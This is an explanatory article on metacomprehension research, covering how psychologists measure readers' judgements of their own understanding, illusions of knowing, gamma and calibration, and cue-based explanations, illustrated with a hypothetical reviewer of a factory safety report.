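# Illusions of comprehension and readers' overconfidence in their own checking

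## What a reader's report of understanding claims, and how to score it

Metacomprehension is a reader's judgement of how well they have understood a text, such as rating a chapter "mostly clear" or expecting to answer four out of five questions on it correctly. Psychologists began studying it around 1980, using methods borrowed from memory research, and have repeatedly found that these judgements are only loosely related to actual understanding. When readers believe they have understood a text but have not, psychologists call it an illusion of knowing. Most experiments use students and short textbook passages, but people make the same kind of judgement at work whenever they read a long document and vouch for it.

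A reviewer who reads a forty-page report on safety in a company's factories and says "I understood it and it checks out" makes two claims. The first is that she understands what the report describes and the reasoning behind its conclusions. The second is that the report has no serious errors. Her word is evidence for the second claim only if she would have noticed such an error had there been one.

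The two claims need different tests. An editor could test the reviewer's understanding by asking her questions whose answers follow from the report but don't appear in it. Testing her checking requires a report with known errors, so the editor might plant ten faults and count how many she finds. If she accepts four of the ten faulty passages, her false approval rate (the share of faulty items that she accepts as correct) is 40%. The editor should also count the sound passages she marks as faulty, since a reviewer who objected to everything would have a false approval rate of zero.

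A reader can understand a passage and still miss an error in it. In *The illusion of knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein more or less treated a missed error as proof of missing understanding. They gave people texts in which neighbouring sentences contradicted each other and told them to look for contradictions. Whenever a reader missed the contradiction and still rated his comprehension as high, they counted an illusion of knowing. *Text validation*, a later series of experiments, casts doubt on that inference. Subjects who had to judge whether sentences were consistent with what they had read overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, accuracy on the inconsistent items was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy on the consistent ones. Most likely, the readers had the relevant facts in memory and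 failed to use them. A reader can also find an error without understanding the passage, as when a proofreader sees that a column of figures does not add up but does not follow the argument the figures support.

### Wording, statements and the situation model

"Understood" is ambiguous, because a reader can retain a text in several forms. *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension* (Wiley, Griffin and Thiede, 2005) distinguishes three levels, following the psychologist Walter Kintsch. The surface form is the exact wording. The text-base is the set of individual statements, however they are worded, with only minor inferences added, such as what a pronoun refers to. The situation model is the reader's mental picture of what the text describes, built by connecting the statements with one another and with prior knowledge. After reading a text about the heart, a reader with a good situation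 model can explain how blood moves through it.

Suppose a reviewer reads on page 12 of the factory report that inspectors visited 12 of the company's 40 plants, and that all 12 had volunteered. On page 31 she reads the conclusion that safety across the company is good. If she remembers the surface form, she would notice if someone changed "visited" to "toured". If she remembers the text-base, she knows that inspectors visited 12 of the 40 plants and that those plants had volunteered. Neither is enough for her to find the fault in the report, which is that plants with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. Every figure in the report may be correct. To see the problem, she has to picture how the 12 plants came to be in the sample, add what she knows about how managers behave, and apply both to the conclusion nineteen pages later.

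Test questions can separate memory for statements from a situation model. In *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019) wrote questions to test each for a text on volcanoes. One memory question was how many of the world's volcanoes lie around the edge of the Pacific, which a single sentence of the text answered (more than half). One inference question was where a volcano is least likely to occur. The best answer, the middle of a continent, is not in the text. Readers have to infer it from the statement that most volcanoes lie along the edges of continents, in island chains or under the sea. The wrong options for the inference questions reused the text's wording, so readers could not find the right answer by recognizing familiar words.

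There is decent evidence that the two kinds of question measure different things. Griffin and colleagues report that readers who could consult the text during the test did substantially better on the memory questions but hardly better on the inference questions. In another group of readers, scores on open "how" and "why" questions about the same topics correlated at 0.52 with scores on the inference tests but at only 0.06 with scores on the memory tests. Having the report open lets a reviewer confirm any single statement in it, but probably does little to show her whether the argument holds.

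A reader can detect some faults without a situation model. If the number of plants is 12 on one page and 14 on another, the text-base is enough, provided that she remembers both figures and compares them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes between a child who never represented one of the conflicting statements and a child who represented both but never compared them. When the fault is in the reasoning, there is often no second statement to compare.

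A situation model can also make errors harder to catch. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many subjects missed contradictions in short paragraphs. When later asked to recall the paragraphs, those subjects often remembered only one of the conflicting statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. The researchers attribute this to too strong a belief in the overall interpretation the readers had formed, or in what they had believed beforehand. *Getting a picture that is both accurate and stable* (2008) found that readers were more likely to add information to their situation model if it was plausible, and more likely to judge it plausible once it was part of the model. A reviewer who misses an error on page 5 may therefore find it more credible by page 30.

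### The standard experiment

Most of what psychologists know about these judgements comes from one experimental design, which Glenberg and Epstein introduced in 1985. As Wiley and colleagues describe it, participants read 15 texts, rated how well they understood each, and took a test on each. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with that person's test scores.

For example, in the first experiment of a recent study, Griffin and colleagues gave 120 undergraduates some practice texts and then six texts of 650 to 900 words, on antibiotics, evolution, volcanoes, intelligence tests, ice ages and monetary policy. After each text, the students estimated how many questions they would get right on a five-question test. After the sixth estimate, they took the tests in the same order of topics. Each text had five multiple-choice questions on details and five on inferences, in separate blocks.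 Each student therefore produced six estimates and, for each kind of test, six scores to compare with them.

The comparison is made within each person because some people habitually give higher ratings than others, and a correlation across people would confuse this habit with insight into what they had understood. Each person needs to read several texts because one text yields only one estimate and one score. If a student expects four and gets two, nobody can tell whether he misjudged his understanding of that text or expects four on every text.

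This design depends on good tests, and the early ones had weaknesses. Wiley and colleagues examined fourteen one-paragraph texts from Glenberg and Epstein's set, which much of the later literature reused. Six had a causal or logical explanatory structure, which calls for a situation model. Five mainly stated a principle and illustrated it, and three argued for or weighed a position. Remembering a text that merely lists facts is nearly the same as comprehending it, so a study that uses such texts may be measuring how well people judge their memory. The early tests also had only one question per text, on its main idea, and a well-informed reader can sometimes answer such a question without reading the text.

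One of the fourteen texts argued against capital punishment because its errors cannot be corrected or compensated for. The test item was a statement about whether the availability of artificial limbs should affect decisions on amputation when doctors disagree. Readers who understood the principle should have marked it true. Wiley and colleagues point out that a reader could follow the argument perfectly and still mark the statement false because he did not think an artificial limb compensates for a lost one. Another could mark it true without seeing any connection to the argument, so the item confused agreement with understanding. Similarly, "it checks out" sometimes means only that the reviewer shares the authors' opinion.

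More questions per text help, though five is still few. Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, gave Dutch sixth-graders five questions on each of six texts and found an internal consistency between 0.24 and 0.45, where 1 would mean that the questions on a text all measured the same thing. When scores are this noisy, even a reader with excellent insight will seem to judge poorly, because his estimates cannot predict the noise. *Metacomprehension*, a review of more than two decades of this research, raises the related concern that the most common method may itself lower the accuracy it is meant to measure. The low accuracy found in these experiments is therefore due partly to the readers and partly to the short tests, and it is hard to say in what proportion.

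The timing of the estimate also matters. Readers can make a prediction before the test, when they have only the experience of reading to go on, or a postdiction afterward, when they have seen the questions and have some sense of how well they answered. *Metacognitive Monitoring in Reading Comprehension*, a study of young readers, collected both kinds, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100% after each text and before any questions, then further ratings for individual answers. Postdictions are usually more accurate, which Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, attribute to familiarity with the task after completing it. Griffin and colleagues warn that readers who have just taken a practice test on the same text can predict their next score from their last one, without consulting their understanding.

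"I understood it" is a prediction, since nobody has yet put a question to the reviewer. "It checks out" resembles a postdiction, because it comes after the work of checking. But the reviewer has less information than a student who has just taken a test, because the student has seen every question, including those he got wrong, while the reviewer has seen only the faults she noticed.

### Relative accuracy, bias and calibration

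Once a researcher has a reader's estimates and scores, there are several ways to compare them, and they answer different questions. Relative accuracy is how well the estimates rank the texts from worst understood to best understood. The usual measure is gamma, or in full the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation. To calculate it, take every possible pair of texts. A pair agrees if the text with the higher estimate also has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Pairs with a tie on either side drop out. Then

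gamma = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs).

Gamma runs from −1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to +1, when every pair is in the right order, and guessing gives about 0. A gamma of 0.6 means the reader has 80% of the untied pairs in the right order. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives typical averages of 0.25 to 0.27, or somewhat under two pairs in three in the right order.

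Gamma depends only on order, so a pair of texts that differ by one point counts as much as a pair that differ by forty. Partly for this reason, Griffin and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* also uses Pearson's correlation, for estimates and scores that both run from 0 to 5, but treats gamma as the better choice for data that are simply right or wrong. The choice does not always matter much, since the two measures gave the same pattern of results in Griffin and colleagues' experiments.

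Bias is the mean estimate minus the mean score. A positive value indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Bias can only be calculated if the estimates and scores are in the same units, so a rating of "4 out of 5 for clarity" can be used to calculate a gamma correlation but not bias.

Calibration is the agreement between how confident someone is and how often she is right. Suppose the reviewer goes through 100 claims in the report and marks 50 as 90% likely to be correct and the other 50 as 60% likely. If she is well calibrated, about 45 claims in the 90% group and 30 in the 60% group will be correct. If instead 30 in the 90% group and 45 in the 60% group are correct, her average confidence and her overall accuracy are both still 75%, so her bias is zero. But both of her confidence levels are wrong, and she trusted the less accurate group more. A colleague who marked every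 claim as 75% likely would be perfectly calibrated over the same 100 claims, but those ratings wouldn't show which claims to recheck.

The word "calibration" can mislead readers of the older literature. In the 1980s, "calibration of comprehension" meant the correlation between a person's ratings and scores across texts, which researchers now call relative accuracy. When Glenberg and three co-authors wrote in 1987 that their data had "almost uniformly demonstrated poor calibration" (quoted by Wiley and colleagues), they were reporting weak correlations, but a present-day reader could easily take them to mean overconfidence. Bol and Hacker use "calibration" for absolute accuracy, the fit between the level of a judgement and the level of performance, and they also apply it to a single overall estimate. In their example, a student expects to get 85% of a test right and does so, but he was confident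 about the answers he got wrong and doubtful about those he got right. They call his calibration perfect and his relative accuracy close to chance.

### Two readers with the same scores

The measures can give very different results. Suppose two readers study the same five texts, predict their percentage scores, take the tests, and get identical scores.

| Text | Score of both readers | Reader one's prediction | Reader two's prediction |
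|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Mean | 50 | 70 | 50 |

Five texts make ten pairs. Reader one's predictions put eight of the pairs in the right order. He misordered C and D, and also A and B, where he expected to do better on A but did better on B. His gamma is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. His predictions average 70 and his scores average 50, so his bias is +20.

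Reader two puts four pairs in the right order (A and B, A and D, B and D, C and E) and six in the wrong order. Her gamma is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, although her bias is zero. The gap between the two readers is wider with Pearson's correlation, which is 0.8 for him and −0.5 for her, because the pairs she gets wrong include all those with the largest differences in score.

Her bias is zero because her overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Her predictions are off by an average of 18 points per text, hardly better than his 20. On text E she expected 55 and scored 30, which is an illusion of knowing by any ordinary standard.

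Which of them is the better judge depends on the decision. Low relative accuracy makes the choice of what to reread worse. Suppose each has time to reread two texts and picks the two with the lowest predictions. Reader one picks D and E. The two weakest were C and E, so he has found one of them and come close on the other. Reader two picks A and D. She leaves out C and E, the texts she understood least, because she had rated them highest.

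Suppose instead that each reader intends to stop studying once the average expected score reaches 65. Reader one expects 70 and stops, though her true average is 50. Reader two correctly expects 50 and keeps going, though she will probably spend the extra time on the wrong texts. Bias harms the decision about when to stop. Bol and Hacker report that overconfident students stop studying too early, while underconfident ones continue with material they have already mastered.

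People act on these judgements, so errors in them have consequences. In the study by Engelen and colleagues, sixth-graders tended to choose the texts they thought they had learned worst for restudy, with a correlation of −0.38 between judgement and choice. When their teachers judged and chose for them, the correlation was −0.60. The pupils' way of choosing was sensible, but their judgements had a relative accuracy of only 0.10, which made them nearly useless for identifying the texts they had learned worst.

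The two failures also differ in how easily somebody else can correct them. If reader one is always about 20 points too high, a supervisor who knows this can subtract 20 from each of his predictions. His bias falls to zero, and his gamma stays at 0.6 because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of his predictions. No such adjustment can fix reader two's ranking. To improve it, somebody would have to find out what she understood, which is what her report was supposed to convey.

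The reviewer's "I understood it" is a single verdict without a number, so none of these figures can be calculated from it yet. To make it scorable, whoever commissions the review could ask her, for each section, how many of five questions about the reasoning she expects to answer correctly, and then ask her such questions on at least some of the sections.

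## How much accuracy to expect from an unaided reader

If the factory reviewer predicted her test score on each section of the report, she would probably rank the sections only slightly better than chance and expect higher scores than she got. Researchers have found this pattern many times in unaided readers, who read as they normally would, without writing summaries or using any other technique to improve their judgement. The size of the shortfall depends on the texts and the tests.

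### Readers who looked for contradictions and missed them

The 1982 experiment by Glenberg and colleagues gave readers favourable conditions for finding contradictions. The 94 participants, students on introductory psychology courses, each read three short texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and political news. Two of the texts ended with two neighbouring sentences that contradicted each other, and the third had no contradiction. The students knew there might be contradictions, because an experimenter had pointed out two in a practice text. They had to write down the numbers of any conflicting sentences and explain the conflict. They could take as long as they liked and look back at the text. They then rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 after a missed contradiction counted as an illusion of knowing.

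In the political text, one sentence reported unexplained swings in party support. In one version, the next sentence offered an explanation for "this stability" in public opinion. In another version, the next sentence ended by concluding that voters' confusion was "stabilizing political opinions". The first wording presents the stability as already known, and the second presents it as new information. Half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs.

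| Length of text | Contradictory information presented as | Students who missed it (of 47) | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already known | 5 | 3 |
| One paragraph | new | 15 | 7 |
| Three paragraphs | already known | 17 | 11 |
| Three paragraphs | new | 29 | 24 |

Illusions of knowing occurred in 10 of 94 cases with the short texts and 35 of 94 with the longer ones. In the worst condition, about half of the students missed a contradiction between two adjacent sentences and still said they had understood the text.

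Glenberg and colleagues attribute the missed contradictions to how readers fit a new sentence to earlier ones. A reader who meets "this stability" looks for the stability in what he has just read, and finds swings instead. If the sentence is presented as a new conclusion, he has nothing to look for, so he adds it to what he has read. A longer text has more earlier material he could connect the sentence to, so he is less likely to compare it with the one sentence it contradicts. They explain readers' confidence separately, suggesting that readers assume by default that they understand, and drop the assumption only when something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. If they are right, a reader who says he understood a text often means little more than that he noticed no problem.

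The ratings differed little between students who found a contradiction and those who missed it. Across all four conditions, students gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they found the contradiction and in 68% of the cases where they missed it. This comparison is hard to interpret because a student who has just found a contradiction has good reason to say that the text was hard to understand.

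The illusions don't seem to have come mostly from a few careless students. Of the 47 students who read the longer texts, 18 had no illusions, 23 had one and 6 had two. This is almost exactly what we would expect if every student had the same chance of an illusion on each text. But each student read only two faulty texts, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between students.

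Students with longer texts were also probably not more reluctant to report a contradiction. They reported one in 30% of the texts that had none, compared with 17% for students with short texts. Longer texts contain more sentences to object to, but these students also made false reports about the last two sentences alone slightly more often (19% against 15%).

A reader can understand a passage and still miss a contradiction in it, so the 1982 results are better evidence about whether readers are right when they say a passage checks out than about whether they are right when they say they understood it.

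### Whether longer texts make it worse

The comparison between one and three paragraphs suggests that illusions become more common as a text gets longer. Before that experiment, Glenberg and colleagues had run two pilot studies with a 1,600-word text on size constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same size when its distance changes. A sentence near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied but never stated. In the first pilot, 92% of the 24 readers said they were "fairly certain" or "very certain" that they understood the passage with the contradiction. In the second, 95% did, and the researchers interviewed the readers afterwards and found that none had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet about it.

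The factory report has this kind of fault, since all 12 of the plants inspected had volunteered. But the pilots don't show how often she would miss such a fault, because nobody had told those readers to look for contradictions. Many of them may also have stopped following the text earlier, since only 67% in the first pilot and 47% in the second were confident about a passage in the middle. If so, it is even more striking that nearly everyone was confident about the last passage.

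Extrapolating from three paragraphs to forty pages would be a mistake. Glenberg and colleagues point out that their students expected only true-or-false questions, which may have encouraged them to connect only neighbouring sentences. They suggest that readers preparing for an essay question might use introductory paragraphs to organize what follows, and could have fewer illusions of comprehension with a longer text.

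Maki and Berry (1984), in *Metacomprehension of text material*, used something closer to a real document. Their undergraduates read sections of an introductory psychology textbook and predicted how well they would answer multiple-choice questions on them. When students took a test immediately after each part, their predictions were somewhat accurate for the first test and inaccurate for the second. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1986), in *Enhancing Calibration*, give the average correlations as 0.23 for the first half of the chapter and about zero for the second. The students may have become tired, the sections may have begun to blur together, or the second half may have been harder to judge for some other reason.

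### Predicting scores on a test

When the test came at least a day after the reading, Maki and Berry found that students who scored above the median had given somewhat higher ratings to the sections whose questions they later answered correctly, while those below the median had not. The correlation was small even for the stronger group, at 0.15, compared with −0.03 for the weaker group.

Glenberg and Epstein's 1985 study, which introduced the standard experiment, found no accuracy. Students rated how confident they were that they could use a principle from each text to judge whether an inference was correct. Although they could see the principle while making the rating, their confidence was unrelated to whether they then judged the inference correctly. Practice didn't help, and neither did making the rating immediately before the test question.

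The researchers suspected that the students did not know how hard the inferences would be. In a second experiment, they therefore showed some students example inference questions with answers for the first three texts, but this made no significant difference, according to Matuschak's notes on *Calibration of comprehension*. In a third, students estimated their comprehension, attempted an inference question, and then estimated their comprehension again. Attempting the question taught them something about their understanding that reading had not. Their initial estimates had a correlation of −0.04 with their performance. After the attempt, the correlation was 0.33 for their judgements of how well they had answered and 0.38 for their revised estimates.

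Rereading a text may not help readers judge how well they understand it. *Enhancing Calibration* describes a 1985 study by Maki and Monson in which students read the second half of a chapter once, twice in a row, or twice with a gap in between. The schedule affected their test scores but not how accurately they predicted those scores. A reviewer who has read a report twice may well understand it better but be no better at telling which sections she has misunderstood.

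### The average across studies

*How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) pooled 94 studies containing 145 independent groups of readers. The average correlation for relative accuracy was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). Accuracy varied with readers' level of education, whether they had practice texts, when they made their predictions, and the format of the test questions. The average for adults may be slightly higher, since Wiley and colleagues report an average of 0.27 across 25 studies from Maki's laboratory.

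A correlation of 0.24 is easier to grasp as a rate of correct rankings. Suppose a reader's estimates and scores both follow a bell curve. The chance that she puts two randomly chosen texts in the right order is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is Pearson's correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.24, this comes to 58%, and the ends of the confidence interval give 57% and 58%. If 0.24 were instead a gamma, the figure would be 62%. A coin would get 50%.

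If the factory report has ten sections, there are 45 pairs to compare. A reviewer with average accuracy would correctly judge which section she understood better in 26 to 28 of them, and guessing would average 22 or 23. If she names the five sections she thinks she understood least, about three will really be in the bottom half, when guessing would give two or three. Her ranking has some value, but rereading only the sections she feels unsure about would leave many of her misunderstandings uncorrected.

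The narrow confidence interval describes the average over groups, and individual readers' correlations vary far more. In an experiment where people judged five texts on unrelated subjects, the mean correlation was 0.32 and the standard deviation was 0.47. With only five texts per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 even if everyone had the same ability, so the spread doesn't show that some people are excellent judges and others are terrible. Someone commissioning a review therefore can't identify a good judge from her predictions on a handful of sections.

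### Whether reading causes overconfidence

Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, examined readers' overall confidence rather than their ranking of texts. Two of their three experiments also tested knowledge, each with about 450 adults recruited online. Participants read a 1,141-word text on either natural selection or comets, and rated their confidence about natural selection before and after reading. They then took a 24-question test that required applying the theory of natural selection to cases such as whales and cacti.

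In the first of these two experiments, people who read about natural selection gained 12 points of confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who read about comets gained 1 point. The natural selection readers also did better on the test, averaging 12 correct answers against 10. Their confidence exceeded their percentage score by 17 points, compared with 14 points for the comet readers. This difference was not statistically significant, though the results are compatible with reading about natural selection increasing overconfidence by up to about 8 points.

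These people were overconfident before they read anything, and reading raised their confidence roughly in step with their knowledge. In the last experiment, participants who received no information about their performance were overconfident by an average of 18 points both before and after reading. Other participants took the test before reading, then found out their own score and the average score of earlier participants. Their overconfidence fell from 15 points to 4 because they became less confident, not because they learned more. In a separate experiment, a warning that most non-experts have a poor grasp of natural selection did not significantly reduce confidence.

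The size of the gap is less reliable than the changes in it. The confidence score averaged participants' answers to five questions, including how they thought they compared with other people, so it was not a prediction of the percentage they would get right. Easier test questions could also make the same readers look less overconfident. Still, the experiments are useful evidence against the idea that a short introduction makes people think they are experts. They suggest that much of the factory reviewer's overconfidence may come from what she believed about her knowledge before she opened the report.

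### How much of the low accuracy is an artefact

Unreliable tests are the most obvious reason to doubt the low correlations. One experiment in *Enhancing Calibration* used a single true-or-false question per text, and readers got about 69% right. If readers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, then 38% of answers came from knowledge and another 31% were lucky guesses. Nearly half of the correct answers would then be luck, and no reader could predict which guesses would succeed.

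To meet this objection, *Enhancing Calibration* asked 40 students four questions about each text, testing whether they recognized its ideas. When the test followed each text immediately, one measure of relative accuracy was significantly above zero. After a delay of about 20 minutes, the correlation was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that unreliable testing was not the problem. This seems too strong, because four questions are still not many, and Wiley and colleagues credit several later researchers, including Weaver in 1990, with showing that estimates of accuracy improve when each text has several questions.

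By a rough calculation, noise in the tests could account for a good deal of the low correlation, but readers would still put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. Engelen and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.24 to 0.45 with sixth-graders. If these values are typical, a measured correlation of 0.24 would correspond to one between 0.36 and 0.49 with what readers had really understood, and readers would put 62% to 66% of pairs in the right order instead of 58%. Tests for adults may well be more reliable, which would make the correction smaller.

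The same basic method can also detect good judgement. Wiley and colleagues cite an experiment on memory for word pairs in which predictions and performance had a correlation of 0.93. That is too high a standard for reading, because people who see the first word of a pair can test themselves by trying to recall the second. Readers judging their understanding of a chapter have no such complete test, because they could be asked many different questions about it.

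Another objection is that the texts may have been too similar in difficulty. If a reader understands six texts equally well, she has no true order to find, and her scores differ mostly by chance. *Enhancing Calibration* replies that confidence and scores both varied, and that neither was bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. This only partly answers the objection, because right-or-wrong scores on single questions vary even when the texts are equally hard.

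Better evidence comes from two experiments at the University of Illinois at Chicago that compared texts on similar topics with texts on different ones. In the first, 160 undergraduates read six excerpts from a psychology textbook and estimated how many of five inference questions they would answer correctly on each. One group read excerpts only from social and personality psychology, while the other read excerpts from several parts of the field. Scores and average estimates were almost the same in both groups, but relative accuracy was significantly lower for the similar texts, where it was not reliably above zero. A narrower range of scores cannot explain that difference, because individuals' scores varied from text to text by about as much in both groups.

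In the second experiment, 203 students read either six excerpts from a biology textbook or six texts on unrelated subjects such as volcanoes and monetary policy. For the biology excerpts, the correlation between students' estimates and their scores was 0.09 when they gave their estimates right after each text and 0.06 when they waited until they had read all six. The correlation was significantly higher for the unrelated texts. The biology excerpts were harder, but the difference remained after adjusting for estimates and scores. Overconfidence was about the same for both sets of texts, and between 62% and 75% of the students in each group in the two experiments were overconfident.

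Most studies have used texts on unrelated subjects, so in this respect their figures are probably too high for someone reading a single document. *Enhancing Calibration* describes an earlier study in which students of music and physics read texts from both fields. Gamma was 0.24 across all the texts but only 0.04 within a field. A music student can rank many of the pairs correctly just by knowing that he understands music theory better than physics, but this doesn't help him decide which of two physics texts he has misunderstood.

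The usual method also leaves out some of the least informative judges. If someone gives every text the same rating, researchers can't calculate a correlation, so they drop that person from the analysis. The two Chicago experiments lost 18 of 178 participants and 13 of 216 this way. A reviewer who calls every section "clear" would be left out too, although her report doesn't help anyone decide which section to reread.

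Better tests might raise the average correlation from 0.24 to between 0.3 and 0.5, but for sections of one document on related topics, the measured value may be nearer 0.1. The same correction for noisy tests would raise a measured value of 0.09 only to between 0.13 and 0.18. Even at 0.18, the reader would put fewer than six pairs of sections in ten in the right order.

### What is unknown about professional reviewers

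Most of the readers in these experiments were undergraduates taking part for course credit or money. Withall and colleagues included adults in their seventies and eighties, so overconfidence is not confined to students, but they excluded people who reported expertise in the subject and did not measure relative accuracy. None of these experiments tested people who review documents for a living. Professionals might do better because they have learned which kinds of faults to look for, or because they are accountable for their mistakes.

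The factory reviewer also works under different conditions from the students in the prediction experiments, who usually read each text once and could not consult it during the test. She can go back to page 12 when she reaches page 31, take notes, and ask the authors what they meant, which could reveal a misunderstanding before she signs off. But Glenberg and colleagues' students could also look back and were told to search for contradictions, and many still missed them.

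The texts in these experiments typically ran from one paragraph to about 1,200 words, so a forty-page report could easily be ten times as long as the longest of them. We can't tell from the experiments whether relative accuracy keeps falling as texts get that long or levels off. A long report gives a reader more chances to discover that she has misunderstood something, for example when a later section makes no sense. But it also gives her more statements to compare and more time to forget the ones she needs.

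## Finding out what the reader's confidence rests on

Unaided readers are only a little better than chance at ranking texts by how well they understood them, but a reader who calls a section clear seldom feels that she is guessing. Most psychologists who study these judgements think that readers cannot observe their own understanding directly and have to infer it from cues, meaning any information or feeling on which they can base a judgement. The factory reviewer, for example, may think she understood the section because it was easy to read or because she already knows a lot about factories. Her judgement will be accurate only to the extent that such cues correspond to what she has understood.

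Koriat set out this explanation, which he called the cue-utilization view, in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (1997). He was writing about memory for word pairs, but researchers now also apply the explanation to reading. The older alternative is the direct-access view, that people sense how strong a memory is and base their predictions on it. This view easily explains why predictions are better than chance, since the strength of the memory would determine both the prediction and the later recall. It is also how people tend to think about themselves. The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994) gives the example of a student who gets a bad grade and protests that he knew the material.

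Koriat sorts cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues are features of the material that suggest how hard it is to learn, such as how closely two words are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as how often someone has gone through the material. Mnemonic cues are a person's own experiences while studying, such as how quickly a word comes to mind. A reviewer who reasons "I have read this section twice, so I must know it" is applying a theory to an extrinsic cue. But the second reading may also feel easier, and that mnemonic cue would raise her confidence without any reasoning.

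### Why psychologists gave up on direct access

In Koriat's first experiment, 32 undergraduates studied 50 pairs of Hebrew words for five seconds each. After each pair, they estimated their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first, and they took the recall test at the end. Half then went through the same list again, and the other half got a new one.

Going through the same list again raised recall by 30 percentage points but raised predictions by only 16. Across both groups, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, while predictions were 35 points higher. If the students had been sensing the strength of their memories, repetition and difficulty should have affected their predictions in the same way as their recall.

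The students' predictions understated the effect of repetition and slightly overstated the effect of difficulty. A defender of direct access can't explain both results by saying that people sense the strength correctly but are cautious about using the whole scale. That caution would make both effects smaller in the predictions than in recall.

Koriat also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people studied related word pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated ones better. They seem to have given too much weight to how easy the pairs looked and too little to how thoroughly they had learned them.

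With practice, people may change which cues they use. In the first round of Koriat's experiment, students' predictions correlated with another group's judgments of how memorable the pairs were (gamma = 0.54). This correlation fell to 0.46 among students who repeated the list but did not fall among those given a new one. Koriat interprets this as a shift from general ideas about difficulty towards experience with the particular pairs. The predictions' relative accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.67 for the students who repeated the list. It rose almost as much for the others, so some or all of the gain may have come from getting used to the task.

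Even the first of these figures is far higher than the averages for texts. The word pairs gave students a useful cue, since anyone can see that "cow" and "milk" will be easier to remember together than "citizen" and "fox". The sections of a report that a reader will misunderstand usually have no such cue.

### How much comes to mind

In a later chapter, *Illusions of Knowing*, Koriat (1998) examined the feeling that one would recognize an answer one can't currently recall. He argues that this feeling depends on how much information comes to mind during the search, and how easily, whether or not that information is correct.

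In one experiment, people studied a four-letter nonsense string such as BKRN and did another task. They then recalled as many of the letters as they could and estimated their chance of recognizing the whole string among alternatives. The more letters they came up with, right or wrong, the higher their estimates. But people who came up with more wrong letters were less likely to recognize the string.

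Their estimates were still quite good, correlating 0.55 with actual recognition, because 90% of the letters they reported were correct. The number of letters they reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well, with a correlation of 0.58. So they don't seem to have known anything about their memory of the string beyond what they had retrieved.

Koriat then used general-knowledge questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind. More people name Sydney than Canberra as the capital of Australia, for example. On ordinary questions, where most of the answers people gave were right, the feeling of knowing correlated with later recognition at 0.50 in one experiment and 0.31 in another. On the deceptive questions, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.18. For the deceptive questions that produced the strongest feelings, people estimated their chance of picking the right answer from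 four options at about 90%, but they picked it about 35% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

People sometimes feel surer of a memory when it is less likely to be right, which is hard to explain if they have direct access to the memory. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, counts such reversals among the starkest evidence against the direct-access view.

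These people did not usually share a single false belief. Everyone who gave a wrong capital for Uganda said Entebbe, but about half of the deceptive questions drew four or more different wrong answers. Koriat's explanation is that these questions call up many loose associations, which people cannot trace to a source and so cannot discount. When he asked Israelis which American state Yale is in, those who couldn't produce an answer still felt strongly that they knew it. When he asked the same about the College of William and Mary, little came to mind, and they correctly felt that they didn't know.

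Koriat deliberately included many deceptive questions, so his results show where the feeling comes from but not how often it misleads people. They also concern single facts, but he cites a 1990 study by Morris as evidence that what comes to mind affects judgements of comprehension too. Later research suggests that the quality of what people retrieve may matter as well as the amount.

Most of what a reader remembers of a chapter is probably correct, so she is less exposed to the Sydney problem. But remembering a lot is a better sign of a good text-base than of a good situation model. The factory reviewer may feel that she understands the inspections because she remembers many facts about them, yet not have noticed the problem with the volunteers.

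Wiley and colleagues also point out that, in an experiment, a text may lead readers to judge whether they follow how its ideas connect, when the test is on details. Their predictions will then be poor even if they judged the connections well. The same can happen when readers judge their memory and are tested on comprehension. So we can't call a cue good or bad without knowing what it is being used to predict.

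### Ease of processing

Ease is a reasonable cue to learning, up to a point. Koriat (2008) found that people remember easily learned items better. Rawson and Dunlosky (2002), in *Are Performance Predictions for Text Based on Ease of Processing?*, found that readers expected to do better on texts whose sentences were well connected. Such texts are generally easier to learn from.

Readers can misjudge their understanding when a text feels easy for some other reason. The National Research Council describes a series of anagram experiments that show this clearly, some of which Jacoby and Kelley reported in 1987. People first read a list of words that included the solutions to half of the anagrams. They then solved all the anagrams, such as "fscar", and rated how hard each would be for other people. They were faster on the anagrams whose solutions they had read and rated them as easier for others,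 although the two sets were equally hard.

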